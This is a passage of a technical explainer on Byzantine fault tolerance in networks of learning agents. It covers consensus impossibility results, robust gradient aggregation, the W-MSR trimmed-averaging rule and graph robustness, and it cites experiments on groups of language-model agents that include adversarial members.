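# Adversarial and faulty agents in networks of learning AI systems

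## What is a faulty or adversarial agent in a network of learning systems?

A network of learning systems is a set of programs, called agents, that each learn from their own data and exchange messages to agree on something, such as the value of a measurement, the parameters of a model, or the answer to a question. A "bad agent" is one that departs from the agreed procedure, either by mistake, which makes it faulty, or deliberately, which makes it adversarial.

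*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes generals camped around an enemy city who can communicate only by messenger and must all adopt the same plan, although some of them are traitors. The loyal generals follow the algorithm, while the traitors may do anything. The paper was about computers with broken components, but engineers have since applied its vocabulary to sensors, robots, machines that train a model jointly and, in the last few years, groups of language models.

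### Three networks that recur

In the simplest network, each agent holds a number, such as a sensor reading, a vote or an estimate of the best setting of some parameter. At each step it replaces this number with a weighted average of its own number and those of its neighbours, the agents it receives messages from. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, write the rule as $x_i[t+1] = \sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j[t]$, where $x_j[t]$ is agent j's number at step t and the weights $w_{ij}$ are positive and add up to one. If the network is well connected and all agents follow the rule, their numbers converge. But if a single agent ignores the rule and sends 100 at every step, all the other agents' numbers will eventually approach 100, provided its messages reach them directly or through intermediaries.

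Joint training usually uses a central server. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) analyses a version in which the server sends the current model parameters to n machines, called workers. Each worker uses its own data to compute a gradient, the direction of parameter change that would raise its error fastest, and sends it back. The server combines the gradients with an aggregation rule and moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. If the rule is a plain mean, one worker can shift the result by any amount by sending a large enough vector.

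Language-model agents exchange text. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each honest agent a starting number between 0 and 50. In every round, each agent sent all the others a proposal with a written justification, then voted on whether to stop. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) had agents answer mathematics and commonsense questions. Each agent scored its neighbours' answers with its own model, discarded some of the lowest-scoring ones and rewrote its own answer using the rest. This rewriting step is also an aggregation rule, though it consists of a prompt and can't be written as a formula.

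### Honest, faulty, adversarial, Byzantine

Suppose five agents measure the temperature of one room, so the number of agents, n, is 5. The designers assume that at most f agents are bad, and they design the network to tolerate that many. If they set f = 1, there may in fact be no bad agents, but if there are two, the guarantee no longer holds.

An honest agent follows the agreed procedure with the data it has. For example, an honest temperature sensor that reads 20 degrees sends 20. A faulty sensor with a loose wire sends 0, and an adversarial sensor sends 30 because someone wants the heating off. *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019) lists several causes in real systems, including software bugs, hardware defects, omitted messages, hacked machines and mislabelled data. Mislabelled data is an awkward case because a worker with poisoned data can execute every step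 correctly and still send a harmful gradient.

A Byzantine agent is a bad agent about which the designer assumes nothing. It may send anything to anyone, in concert with other bad agents. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020) even allows the bad workers to know the state of every other worker. Milder assumptions exist. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (1988), rank four:

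- a fail-stop agent works correctly until it halts for good;
- an agent with omission faults follows the procedure but loses some messages;
- an authenticated Byzantine agent behaves arbitrarily but cannot forge another agent's signature;
- a Byzantine agent behaves arbitrarily in a network without signatures.

A guarantee against the last kind also covers the other three, so theorists favour it because they don't have to predict what a failure will look like. But such a guarantee is pessimistic. As Anand and Pappas (2026) point out in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, a limit proved for Byzantine agents means that some sufficiently clever behaviour can break the network beyond that limit. The bad agents found in practice may be much less clever.

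Equivocation means telling different things to different agents in the same round, as when the bad thermometer sends 20 to two of its neighbours and 30 to the other two. It requires point-to-point messages to more than one recipient, so an agent cannot equivocate if all its neighbours hear the same broadcast or if workers report to a single server. LeBlanc and colleagues therefore reserve the word "malicious" for an agent that may choose its values freely but must send the same one to all its neighbours. Usage varies, and the agents that Berdoz and colleagues call Byzantine cannot equivocate, forge identities or suppress messages, so they are malicious by LeBlanc and colleagues' definition.

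The meaning of "honest" also varies. Lee and colleagues count any agent that is not adversarial as honest, even if it hallucinates, yet they also classify hallucinating agents as Byzantine. Their main test has seven agents, of which four run a strong model, two run a weak one and one is adversarial. Six of these agents are honest by their definition, but only four would be if honesty excluded error.

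### Agreement, validity and liveness

Agreement is exact if all honest agents end with the same value, and approximate if they end with values within a small distance of each other. Lamport and colleagues illustrate approximate agreement with lieutenants who must attack within ten minutes of one another. The two kinds are the same when the values are whole numbers and the permitted distance is less than one.

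Agents can agree on a value unrelated to their inputs. Five thermometers programmed to output 7 whatever they measure will always agree. Validity rules this out by tying the agreed value to the honest agents' starting values, though definitions vary in strictness. Dwork and colleagues require only that if all the agents start with the same value, they decide on that value. LeBlanc and colleagues require the outcome to lie between the lowest and highest honest starting values, and Berdoz and colleagues require it to be one of those values. If the honest agents start with 10, 20 and 40, an outcome of 25 meets the second condition but not the third, and the first does not apply because the starting values differ. Anand and Pappas call any run in which the honest agents finish on the same number a "valid consensus", so their success rates measure agreement, not validity. In joint training, the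 agents start with data rather than values, and the corresponding aim is a model that performs well on average across the honest workers' data.

These conditions don't guarantee that the answer is true. If every honest thermometer reads two degrees high, a valid outcome is also two degrees high. Lee and colleagues use questions with known answers, so they can test for correctness separately.

Liveness is the requirement that the honest agents finish by reaching a decision. Five agents that hesitate between 20 and 21 until time runs out fail this requirement, even though they never settled on a wrong value. An adversary that cannot control which value the agents choose may still be able to stop them from choosing one, so Berdoz and colleagues record a timeout separately from a run that stops without a valid agreement.

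### Timing, and where the bad agents sit

Whether agents can tell if a silent agent has crashed or its message is just late depends on the network's timing. A synchronous network has known upper limits on how long a message takes and on how much faster one agent runs than another, so agents can work in rounds and treat a missing message as a fault. An asynchronous network has no such limits. Dwork and colleagues note that earlier papers proved no deterministic procedure can guarantee consensus in such a network if even one agent may crash.

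Partial synchrony lies between synchrony and asynchrony. Either message delays have a limit that nobody knows, or the limit is known but holds only after some unknown time. In the second case, a procedure must never let honest agents decide on conflicting values, however late messages arrive, but it doesn't have to finish until the limit holds. The experiments of Berdoz and colleagues and of Anand and Pappas are all synchronous, so the language models in them don't face this difficulty.

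The number f can also bound different things. In LeBlanc and colleagues' F-total model, at most F agents in the whole network are bad. In their F-local model, every honest agent has at most F bad neighbours, and the total can be much larger. For example, a hundred agents might form a circle, each listening to the two nearest agents on each side. If every fifth agent is bad, there are twenty bad agents, but each honest agent hears exactly one of them, so the 1-local condition holds. Two bad agents side by side would violate it, even if they were the only bad agents in the network, because an honest agent next to them hears both.

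A network that satisfies the local bound is not necessarily safe, because safety also depends on which agents are connected to each other, but satisfying the bound can determine whether the network is safe. *Consensus of Multi-Agent Networks in the Presence of Adversaries* (2012) describes a network that cannot in general tolerate two malicious agents, but can when no honest agent has both as neighbours. The local bound suits large networks in which no agent sees the whole network. It is harder to justify against an attacker who can choose which agents to corrupt, because the attacker would pick adjacent ones.

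### What learning changes

In classical fault tolerance, engineers run several copies of a deterministic program and give each copy the same inputs in the same order. Copies that work correctly must produce identical outputs, so any difference means that something has failed. As long as most copies work, a vote recovers the right output.

Honest learners can send different gradients. The most studied reason is that their data differ, which researchers call heterogeneity. Allouah and colleagues measure it as the average squared distance between each honest worker's gradient and the mean of all honest gradients, and assume that this never exceeds some constant G². For example, suppose four honest workers send the one-dimensional gradients 1, 1, 1 and 5, the last because its data are unusual. Their mean is 2, and the average squared distance from it is 3. If a bad worker also sends 5, the server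 receives two identical outliers and cannot tell from the gradients which one is honest. If it takes the median to be safe, it gets 1 and in effect discards the unusual data.

The median of the four honest gradients alone is also 1, so the error would occur even without a bad worker. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* similarly reports that existing aggregation rules failed to converge on heterogeneous data even when no adversary was present. A defence against bad agents can therefore harm training by treating honest minorities as attackers.

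Sampling is another source of difference. Workers commonly compute their gradients on a few random examples to save time, so the same worker would send two different gradients if asked twice. A language model draws each word at random from a distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how spread out that distribution is. Agents can also differ because of their histories. In the experiment of Berdoz and colleagues, each agent received its own current proposal and its own private notes from the previous round, so two copies of one model soon had different input texts.

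How much this matters for language models has not been measured well. Berdoz and colleagues ran 600 simulations with no bad agents, and only 41.6% ended in valid consensus. Honest language models can therefore fail to agree, but the result does not measure how far identical copies diverge, because the agents were deliberately given different starting numbers and some prompts warned of possible adversaries.

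Learning agents also keep changing. A worker's gradients shift as the shared model improves, and a language-model agent's answers shift as its history grows, so a record of normal behaviour goes out of date. This makes it difficult to monitor drift, the gradual change in an agent's outputs or parameters. Faults can also be temporary. Lee and colleagues describe faulty agents as temporarily Byzantine, since a later round of refinement may correct their answers.

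A network of learners therefore has to use a tolerance rather than test for equality. A narrow tolerance excludes honest agents with unusual data, but one wide enough to admit them all also lets a bad agent stay inside it and push steadily in one direction. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that an adversary could evade the filter they tested, which removes extreme values, by keeping its proposals within the range of honest ones.

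### Detecting, identifying and isolating

Detecting a bad agent means knowing that one is present, identifying it means knowing which agent it is, and isolating it means ending its influence on the others. The five thermometers, now labelled A to E, show that an agent can detect a bad agent without being able to identify it. Suppose again that f = 1 and that the network delivers every message intact. E sends 20 to A and B and 30 to C and D, then states that it sent 20 to everyone. C reports that it received 30. One of these two statements must be false, so A has detected a bad agent, but it cannot tell whether that agent is C or E.

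Then D reports 30 as well. If E were honest, C and D would both be bad, and the design allows for only one bad agent. So E is identified. The inference depends entirely on f = 1, because with f = 2 the reports from C and D could be a joint attempt to discredit E. (It also needs enough witnesses. With three agents and one of them bad, the conflict cannot be resolved, which is the root of the rule that exact agreement without signatures requires fewer than a third of the agents to be bad.)

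A, B, C and D isolate E by ignoring everything it sends. C and D could have done this from the start, because each had received the 30 that E denied sending. A and B were in doubt, but they could also have acted earlier, when only C had spoken, by ignoring both C and E. That would certainly have excluded the bad agent, but it would also have excluded an honest one, and A and B would not have learned which was which.

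All of this started because two statements contradicted each other. If E had sent 30 to all four neighbours, there would have been no contradiction. E might be adversarial, or it might be an honest agent whose thermometer is next to a radiator. The others would have to judge how likely an honest agent in E's position is to read 30.

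## Why does exact agreement fail once a third of the agents can lie?

Suppose ten agents must choose between attack and retreat by majority vote, and a tie means retreat. Five honest agents favour attack, four favour retreat, and the tenth agent lies. It sends "attack" to some of the others, who count six votes to four and attack. It sends "retreat" to the rest, who count five to five and retreat. The liar can split the group because every agent accepts its vote without checking it.

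The obvious fix is for the agents to compare what they received. Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, worked out when this can succeed. Each of n agents has a private value, and at most f agents are bad. The goal is for all the honest agents to end up with the same list of n values. Each honest agent's entry must be its true value, but a bad agent's entry can be anything. The honest agents can then all apply the same rule to the list, such as a majority or a median, and will get the same result.

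They proved that, without signatures, a procedure can guarantee this if and only if n ≥ 3f + 1. Tolerating one liar therefore requires at least four agents, two liars seven, three liars ten and four liars thirteen.

For the theorem, Lamport and colleagues assume that every message arrives as it was sent, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that the receiver can tell when an expected message is missing. They also assume that every pair of agents can communicate directly. "Without signatures" means that agent B cannot prove to the others what agent S sent it. In practice, communication lines also fail. A broken line looks the same as a broken agent at one end of it, so each broken line counts toward the allowance f.

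A hardware fault can have the same effect as a deliberate lie. Lamport and colleagues describe a faulty input device that puts a marginal voltage on a shared wire, so that some processors read a 0 and others a 1. Connecting every processor to the same wire therefore doesn't guarantee that they all read the same value.

### Three agents and one liar

Two good processors can outvote a bad one only if they received the same input, and the bad one can prevent that. Three processors therefore can't always tolerate one faulty one, though engineers used to assume they could, according to a note on Microsoft's web page for the paper by Pease and colleagues.

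It is enough to study how one agent, the sender S, passes an order to two receivers, A and B. Honest receivers must carry out the same order, and if S is honest, that order must be the one S sent. After hearing from S, the receivers tell each other what they heard. The table gives three cases, each with a different liar.

| Liar | S sends A | S sends B | A tells B that S sent | B tells A that S sent |
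|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | attack | attack | attack | retreat |
| S | attack | retreat | attack | retreat |
| A | retreat | retreat | attack | retreat |

When B is the liar, S is honest and ordered an attack, so A must attack. When S is the liar, A receives the same messages: "attack" from S and "retreat" from B. A cannot tell these cases apart, so it attacks in both.

B has the same difficulty. When A is the liar, S is honest and ordered a retreat, so B must retreat. B receives the same messages when S is the liar, so it retreats then too. This means that when S lies, A attacks and B retreats, although both are honest.

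Lamport and colleagues give a version of this argument and then warn readers to be very suspicious of it, because they had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. The argument is weak because it covers only one exchange of reports. Perhaps A and B could expose the liar by exchanging more.

Pease and colleagues prove that the three agents can't guarantee agreement even with unlimited rounds. In their proof, the liar in each case copies its messages from another case. When S lies, it sends A whatever an honest S with the order "attack" would send in the case where B is the liar. It sends B whatever an honest S with the order "retreat" would send in the case where A is the liar. When A or B is the liar, it sends what it would have sent as an honest agent deceived by S. These instructions refer to one another, but they aren't circular, because an agent's messages in one round depend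 only on earlier rounds. One can therefore write out the whole conversation round by round, and the cases that looked the same to A or B after one exchange still look the same after any number of rounds.

### From three agents to ten

Suppose a procedure let ten agents reach exact agreement even if four of them lie. Three computers could then run it, with one simulating four agents and the other two simulating three each. If one computer lies, at most four of the ten simulated agents lie, so the procedure still works. Each honest computer adopts the decision of the agents it simulates. Three computers could then reach agreement despite one liar, which is impossible, so the ten-agent procedure can't exist.

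Lamport and colleagues use this argument, which works whenever n ≤ 3f because the agents can then be divided into three groups of at most f. It fails for ten agents and three liars because one of the groups would have at least four agents, and a bad computer simulating that group would produce more liars than the procedure is designed to tolerate. They also use simulation to show that the limit in their problem still holds when the agents only need to agree approximately on a time of attack.

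An honest majority (n ≥ 2f + 1) is not enough, and the proof that 3f + 1 agents suffice shows where the extra f agents are needed. In the procedure of Pease and colleagues, an agent can accept a value straight away if more than (n + f)/2 agents consistently support it. Any two groups of that size share more than f members, so they share at least one honest agent and can't support different values. But the liars may refuse to cooperate, so the honest agents must be able to form such a group on their own. That requires n − f > (n + f)/2, which simplifies to n > 3f.

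With ten agents and three liars, the group needs seven members, and exactly seven agents are honest. With four liars it needs eight, but only six are honest. Lowering the requirement to six wouldn't help, because two groups of six out of ten may share only two members, and both could be liars.

### Four agents and one liar

Now suppose there is a third receiver, C, and S is the liar. S sends "attack" to A and B and "retreat" to C. Each receiver tells the other two what it heard from S. Each then has three reports, including its own from S. Two are "attack" and one is "retreat", so all three receivers follow the majority and attack.

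If S is honest and C is the liar, S sends "attack" to everyone, but C may tell A and B that it heard "retreat". A still has "attack" from S and B, and B has it from S and A, so both attack. They would also attack if C told them different things, because each would still have two honest reports and only one from C.

A receives the same three reports in both cases, so it can't tell whether S or C is the liar, but it acts correctly in both. (C can identify S when S lies, since A and B can't both be faulty.) Pease and colleagues note that the procedure need not reveal who is faulty for the agents to reach exact agreement.

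S can also stay silent or, if there are more than two possible orders, send a different one to each receiver. The receivers need a default order for both cases, and Lamport and colleagues use "retreat". A receiver that hears nothing from S acts as if it had heard "retreat". If S sends three different orders, all three receivers end up with the same three reports and no majority, so they all choose "retreat".

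To agree on a value that depends on everyone's input, the four agents run the procedure four times, with a different agent as the sender each time. Suppose the three honest agents have temperature readings of 20, 20 and 21, and the fourth agent sends different numbers to different agents. The honest agents still end up with the same list, perhaps 20, 20, 21 and 1,000, but they need a sensible rule for combining it. If they take the mean, they agree exactly on 265.25, which is useless, whereas the median gives 20.5. Lamport and colleagues point out that in a majority vote between two options, a few liars can change the result only when the honest agents are almost evenly divided, and then neither option could be called bad.

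### The cost in rounds, messages and links

One round of relaying is not enough to handle two liars, because an agent can also tell different agents different things about what it heard. With seven agents and f = 2, each of the six receivers treats what it heard from S as a new order and sends it to the other five using the four-agent method, adapted to six agents. If S is bad, only one of the six receivers is a liar, which the method can handle. If S is honest, two of the receivers may be liars, but the four honest receivers are a majority, and their reports reach each other correctly.

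The procedure needs another round of messages for each extra liar, so coping with f liars takes f + 1 rounds. Lamport and colleagues credit Fischer and Lynch with proving that no procedure can cope with f liars in fewer rounds in the worst case. Roughly, the extra round is needed because a chain of f agents passing on a message could all be liars, but a chain of f + 1 must include an honest one.

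The number of messages grows much faster. The last round alone takes (n − 1)(n − 2)…(n − f − 1) messages to pass on a single agent's value. With four agents, one of them a liar, that is 6. With ten agents, three of them liars, it is 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 3,024 for each of the ten agents' values. In later procedures the number of messages grows only polynomially. Exact agreement therefore does not inherently require as many messages as the original method uses, but the f + 1 rounds are harder to avoid.

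In some networks, agents can't all communicate directly. For example, ten agents might be arranged in a circle, each able to talk only to its two neighbours. Messages between agents X and Y, on opposite sides, can travel by two routes. If X sends "attack" by both routes and a liar on one of them changes it to "retreat", Y receives one of each. Y would receive the same messages if X had sent "retreat" and a liar on the other route had changed it to "attack", so Y can't tell which message X sent. A circle therefore can't guarantee exact agreement with even one liar, no matter how many agents are in it.

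The general condition depends on the network's connectivity, the smallest number of agents whose removal would disconnect some of the remaining agents from the others. *Resilient distributed machine learning* (Su, 2021) shows that in networks with two-way links, where agents may relay messages, n must be at least 3f + 1 and the connectivity must be at least 2f + 1. Any two agents then have 2f + 1 routes between them that share no intermediate agent. At most f of these routes pass through a liar, so most of them are honest. If the connectivity were only 2f, liars could control half the routes, as in the circle.

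A network of ten agents, three of them liars, needs a connectivity of 7, so every agent must have direct links to at least seven of the other nine. That requires at least 35 of the 45 possible links. The original relay method of Lamport and colleagues would need all 45, although they mention a newer algorithm that needs fewer. One-way links require a more complicated condition, because X may be able to reach Y even if Y cannot reach X.

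### When messages can be late

So far the network has been synchronous, which lets the agents know when to stop waiting for messages. In an asynchronous network, no deadline is safe, and agreement becomes impossible to guarantee under much milder conditions.

*Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proves that no deterministic procedure can guarantee agreement when messages can take any amount of time to arrive and one agent may stop without warning. Agents never lie or fail in any other way, and the network delivers every message correctly and exactly once. Each agent starts with a 0 or a 1. Agreement requires only that at least one agent eventually decides, that all agents that decide choose the same value, and that each value is a possible outcome.

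A state of the system is "open" (Fischer and colleagues say "bivalent") if either outcome is still possible from it. The proof has two steps.

- At least one starting state is open. Suppose instead that the starting values always fixed the outcome. Take starting values that lead to 0 and change them one agent at a time until they lead to 1. At some point, changing a single agent's value, say A's, flips the outcome. But A might crash before sending anything. The others would then have to decide without knowing A's value, so they would make the same decision in both cases.
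- From any open state, the network can deliver the oldest waiting message, perhaps after some others, and still leave the state open. If it couldn't, the outcome would have to depend on the order of two steps. Steps by two different agents lead to the same state in either order, so both steps would have to belong to one agent, say A. But the others must be able to decide if A goes silent, and without hearing from A they can't know which step came first.

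With unlucky timing, the second step can repeat forever, so the agents never decide even though the network delivers every message. No agent crashes in this sequence, but the possibility of a crash prevents agreement because the others can't simply wait for a silent agent. If agents could crash only before the start, they could reach agreement using a procedure from Fischer and colleagues, as long as more than half of them were alive.

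They also say that their result doesn't make agreement impossible in practice. It depends on delays following exactly the wrong pattern forever, and a designer can avoid it by slightly relaxing the requirements for agreement or making slightly stronger assumptions about the system. Dolev, Dwork and Stockmeyer extended the analysis in *On the Minimal Synchronism Needed for Distributed Consensus* by varying the timing assumptions and other features of the system. Two ways of avoiding the result matter most here.

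One option is to let agents toss coins and require only that they finish with probability 1. An endless run is then possible but has probability zero. The other option is to assume partial synchrony. According to the 2007 Dijkstra Prize citation (DISC, 2007), the paper by Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer helped show that a system can avoid conflicting decisions at all times and make progress when the network is stable.

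Neither approach lets the network tolerate more liars. A procedure designed for late messages must also work when every message arrives promptly, so the argument about three agents applies to it. Coin tosses don't help A distinguish the cases either, because a liar can toss coins just as an honest agent would.

When messages can be late, counting them also shows the limit more directly. An agent can wait for only n − f messages, since the f bad agents may never send any. But the f missing messages might come from honest agents that are merely slow, so f of the messages that did arrive could be lies. The other n − 2f messages are honest, and they outnumber the lies only if n − 2f > f, which again gives n > 3f. With ten agents and f = 3, an agent waits for seven messages, of which at least four are honest. With f = 4, it waits for six, of which as few as two might be honest.

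Protocols that reach the limit exist for both asynchronous and partially synchronous networks. Fischer and colleagues cite a 1984 protocol by Bracha for asynchronous networks that tolerates ⌊(n − 1)/3⌋ bad agents out of n, or three out of ten. In partially synchronous networks, tolerating f Byzantine agents again requires n ≥ 3f + 1.

### A limit on guarantees

The theorem concerns what a procedure can guarantee against every possible behaviour of the bad agents, not how likely it is to fail. Ten agents, four of them bad, may still agree every time if the bad ones only make random errors, or if they all happen to send everyone the same value. To defeat the three-agent procedure, the liar had to choose messages that deceived both honest agents in a consistent way. A broken sensor is unlikely to do this by accident.

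Having enough agents also doesn't guarantee that a particular procedure is safe. Ten agents can tolerate up to three liars, but the simple vote at the start of this section failed with only one. Those agents needed the extra rounds in which agents compare reports.

Anand and Pappas found both kinds of mismatch in groups of language-model agents that were trying to agree on a whole number. They used fifteen honest agents and varied the number of bad ones, so the condition n ≥ 3f + 1 held for up to seven bad agents. With only two bad agents and a temperature of 0.7, the honest agents failed to agree in all ten runs. The theorem guarantees that some procedure will produce agreement when the condition holds, but prompting a model to move towards the other agents' proposals is evidently not such a procedure. When they added their filter for extreme values, the agents agreed in nearly every run,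 including runs with more than seven bad agents.

They attribute the success beyond the limit to their bad agents proposing extreme values. Another reason is that each bad agent broadcast a single proposal to all its neighbours. On a complete network, every honest agent therefore heard the same number from a given liar, whereas the impossibility proof relies on a liar that can tell A one thing and B another. The one-third limit did not closely fit that experiment, so success beyond it is weak evidence about how the same agents would cope with a liar that can tell different agents different things.

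## How many bad neighbours can an averaging agent withstand?

The procedures for exact agreement pass messages along many routes, so agents need to know something about the network beyond their own neighbours. An averaging agent needs only its own number and its neighbours' numbers. The honest agents' numbers may never become equal, but they can come as close as one likes, which is enough for approximate agreement.

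Suppose four agents all hear one another. Three are honest and start at 10, 12 and 14, while the fourth sends 100 every time. If the honest agents take the plain mean, each moves to (10 + 12 + 14 + 100)/4 = 34. In the next round they average three 34s and a 100, which gives 50.5, and the round after that gives 62.9. Their distance from 100 shrinks by a quarter each round, so they converge to 100.

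The honest agents keep averaging their values with their neighbours', while the stubborn agent never changes its own, so they all converge to its value. Giving it less weight only slows this down. If each honest agent gives it a weight of 1%, the distance between their values and its value shrinks by 1% a round, and they still converge to it. Zhang and Sundaram (2011), in *Robustness of Information Diffusion Algorithms to Locally Bounded Adversaries*, point out that this may be acceptable when the network has a legitimate leader. However, any agent can take that role by keeping its value fixed.

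### Dropping the extremes

LeBlanc and colleagues analyse a small change to the averaging rule, which they call W-MSR, for Weighted-Mean-Subsequence-Reduced. Each honest agent assumes that at most F of its neighbours are bad, without knowing which. In every round it does the following:

1. It sorts the values it has received.
2. Of the values above its own, it drops the F largest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
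3. Of the values below its own, it drops the F smallest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
4. It moves to a weighted average of its own value and the values that remain.

With F = 1 and equal weights, the first round of the example goes like this.

| Agent's own value | Receives | Drops | Averages | Moves to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12, 14, 100 | 100 | 10, 12, 14 | 12 |
| 12 | 10, 14, 100 | 10, 100 | 12, 14 | 13 |
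| 14 | 10, 12, 100 | 10, 100 | 12, 14 | 13 |

In the second round the agent at 12 moves to 12.67 and the other two stay at 13. The gap between the honest values then shrinks to a third of its size each round, and after six rounds it is less than 0.01.

The honest agents' values never leave the range in which they started. At most F neighbours can send a number higher than every honest value, and all such numbers lie above the receiving agent's own, so they are among the ones it drops. The same goes for numbers that are too low. The remaining numbers lie between the lowest and highest honest values, so any average of them does too. The highest honest value therefore never rises and the lowest never falls. LeBlanc and colleagues note that this holds on any network, however sparse, even if the bad agents send different numbers to different neighbours.

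A bad agent can still shift the result within the range of the honest starting values. Those values have a mean of 12, but the agents end up near 13 because two of them dropped the 10 along with the 100. If the bad agent had sent −100, they would have ended near 11. An adversary has a reason to send ordinary-looking values under this filter. Sending 14 would pull the agents up slightly more than sending 100, because the honest agent at 14 would keep that value and move to 13.33 instead of 13.

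The guarantee also depends on choosing F correctly. If a second bad agent joins and sends 100 while the honest agents still use F = 1, each honest agent drops one 100 and keeps the other. The honest agents move to 34, 42 and 42, and then towards 100.

A simpler defence would be for each agent to ignore any value that differs from its own by more than, say, 1. Zhang and Sundaram argue that a patient adversary could defeat it. Once the honest agents have settled at 12, the adversary sends 12.9. The honest agents move to about 12.2, the adversary sends 13.1, and so on. After a hundred rounds the honest agents are above 34, although every message passed the test. W-MSR compares values by rank, so the honest agents would drop 12.9 just as they dropped 100.

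Dropping extreme values is a much older idea than W-MSR. Zhang and Sundaram describe an earlier algorithm for networks in which every agent hears every other. It achieves approximate agreement despite F Byzantine agents if there are more than 3F agents in a synchronous network, or more than 5F in an asynchronous one. The asynchronous result is consistent with the impossibility proof of Fischer and colleagues, because approximate agreement only requires the agents' values to keep getting closer, without the agents ever having to settle on one of two incompatible outcomes.

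### Many links in the wrong places

W-MSR can keep agents' values within the honest range without bringing them to agreement. If the links are badly placed, the agents may never change their values.

LeBlanc and colleagues give an example with eight agents in two groups of four. Every agent hears the other three in its group and two agents in the other group. The agents in one group start at 10, those in the other start at 20, and all use F = 2. An agent at 10 receives three 10s and two 20s, drops both 20s and stays at 10. An agent at 20 likewise drops both 10s and stays at 20. The two groups therefore never agree, even though the network has no bad agents.

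This network has 20 of the 28 possible links and a connectivity of 5. If its agents relayed messages, they could reach exact agreement despite two bad agents, since that requires only seven agents and a connectivity of 5. Connectivity counts routes through intermediate agents, but an averaging agent uses only its direct links, and enough of those must lead to agents that disagree with it.

Robustness measures this. A group of agents is r-reachable if at least one member has r or more neighbours outside the group. A network is r-robust if, for any two non-empty groups that don't overlap, at least one is r-reachable. In the example, every agent has only two neighbours outside its group, so the network is not 3-robust.

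Two groups matter because the agents with the highest values form one and the agents with the lowest values form the other. Agents outside the high group all have lower values, so a member that hears from F + 1 of them drops at most F, keeps at least one and moves down. This only needs to happen at one end, because the range of values then begins to shrink from that side.

But the one well-connected member may be bad. LeBlanc and colleagues give an example of a 3-robust network in which two groups each have only one member with three outside neighbours. If those two members are bad and keep their values fixed, honest agents using F = 2 in the two groups never agree.

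They therefore define a stronger property. A network is (r, s)-robust if every pair of non-empty groups that don't overlap meets at least one of two conditions: all the agents in one of the groups have at least r neighbours outside that group, or at least s agents across the two groups have at least r neighbours outside their own group. When at most F agents in the whole network are bad, and each sends the same value to all its neighbours, W-MSR succeeds if and only if the network is (F + 1, F + 1)-robust.

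An attack proves the "only if" part. If the property fails for some pair of groups, at most F members across the two groups have at least F + 1 neighbours outside their own group, and each group has at least one member with fewer. The attacker corrupts the members who have at least F + 1 and holds one group at 10 and the other at 14. The remaining members discard every value they receive from outside their group, so they never change their own values.

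For the "if" part, suppose the highest and lowest honest values approached two different limits. Some honest agent near one of the limits would always have F + 1 neighbours outside the group near its own limit, and each round would pull such an agent inwards by at least a fixed fraction of the distance. After finitely many rounds no honest agent would remain near one of the limits, which is a contradiction.

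A complete network meets the condition of (F + 1, F + 1)-robustness whenever n ≥ 2F + 1. The smaller of any two groups contains at most half the agents, so each of its members hears from at least half the network outside the group. A network of ten agents can therefore withstand four bad ones, one more than the limit for exact agreement.

The extra tolerance disappears if bad agents can equivocate, meaning they can send different values to different agents. Suppose there are two honest agents, at 10 and 14, and one bad agent. If the bad agent sends 10 to both, the agent at 14 receives two 10s, drops one and moves to 12. Any other single value would also move at least one honest agent. But if the bad agent sends 10 to the agent at 10 and 14 to the agent at 14, each honest agent drops the other's value and never moves.

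An equivocating agent can in effect belong to both groups at once, so only the links between honest agents help. Zhang and Sundaram prove that W-MSR succeeds if the network without its bad agents is (F + 1)-robust. A complete network of n − F honest agents meets this condition when n − F ≥ 2F + 1, or n ≥ 3F + 1. Equivocation therefore imposes the same one-third limit on approximate agreement as on exact agreement.

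### Bad agents spread through a large network

In the F-local model, F limits only how many bad neighbours each honest agent has. Zhang and Sundaram show that W-MSR succeeds in this model if the network is (2F + 1)-robust, even against equivocation. Deleting up to F neighbours of each honest agent lowers the robustness by at most F, so the network keeps the (F + 1)-robustness that the honest agents need. The links may also change over time, as long as the network is (2F + 1)-robust at least once in every period of some fixed length.

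They also show that W-MSR can fail if the network is not (F + 1)-robust. If the network is (F + 1)-robust but not (2F + 1)-robust, whether W-MSR works depends on the particular network. An example is the circle of a hundred agents from the first section, where each agent hears two others on either side and every fifth agent is bad. Here F = 1, and the circle is 2-robust but not 3-robust.

Four honest agents sit between any two neighbouring bad agents. Suppose these four start at 10 and the bad agents on both sides also send 10. The honest agent at each end of the block also hears one agent beyond its bad neighbour. It drops that agent's value if it is higher than 10, so all four stay at 10 permanently. Two other bad agents can hold another block at 14 in the same way. Four bad agents out of a hundred can therefore prevent agreement without equivocating. For every F, Zhang and Sundaram construct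 a 2F-robust network that fails, so the requirement of 2F + 1 cannot be lowered in general. Circles of this type are called circulant graphs, and *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017) states the F-local and F-total conditions side by side.

Robustness is hard to check because the definition covers every pair of groups. In 2011 Zhang and Sundaram knew of no efficient test for an arbitrary network, but they found an easy way to build a robust one. It starts with a small r-robust network and adds agents one at a time, linking each to at least r existing agents. For F = 1, one can start with five agents that all hear one another, which form a 3-robust network, and link each new agent to any three existing ones. A network of a hundred agents then needs only 295 of the 4,950 possible links, or about 6%, whereas the eight agents that could not agree had 71% of their possible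 links.

The F-local assumption can still fail. If many newcomers link to the same few agents, an attacker who corrupts two of those gives many honest agents two bad neighbours. Tolerating more bad neighbours also takes more links, since every agent in an r-robust network needs at least r neighbours. No network of n agents can be more than ⌈n/2⌉-robust, and *Construction of the Sparsest Maximally r-Robust Graphs* (2024) covers how to reach that maximum with as few links as possible.

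### Agents that pool evidence

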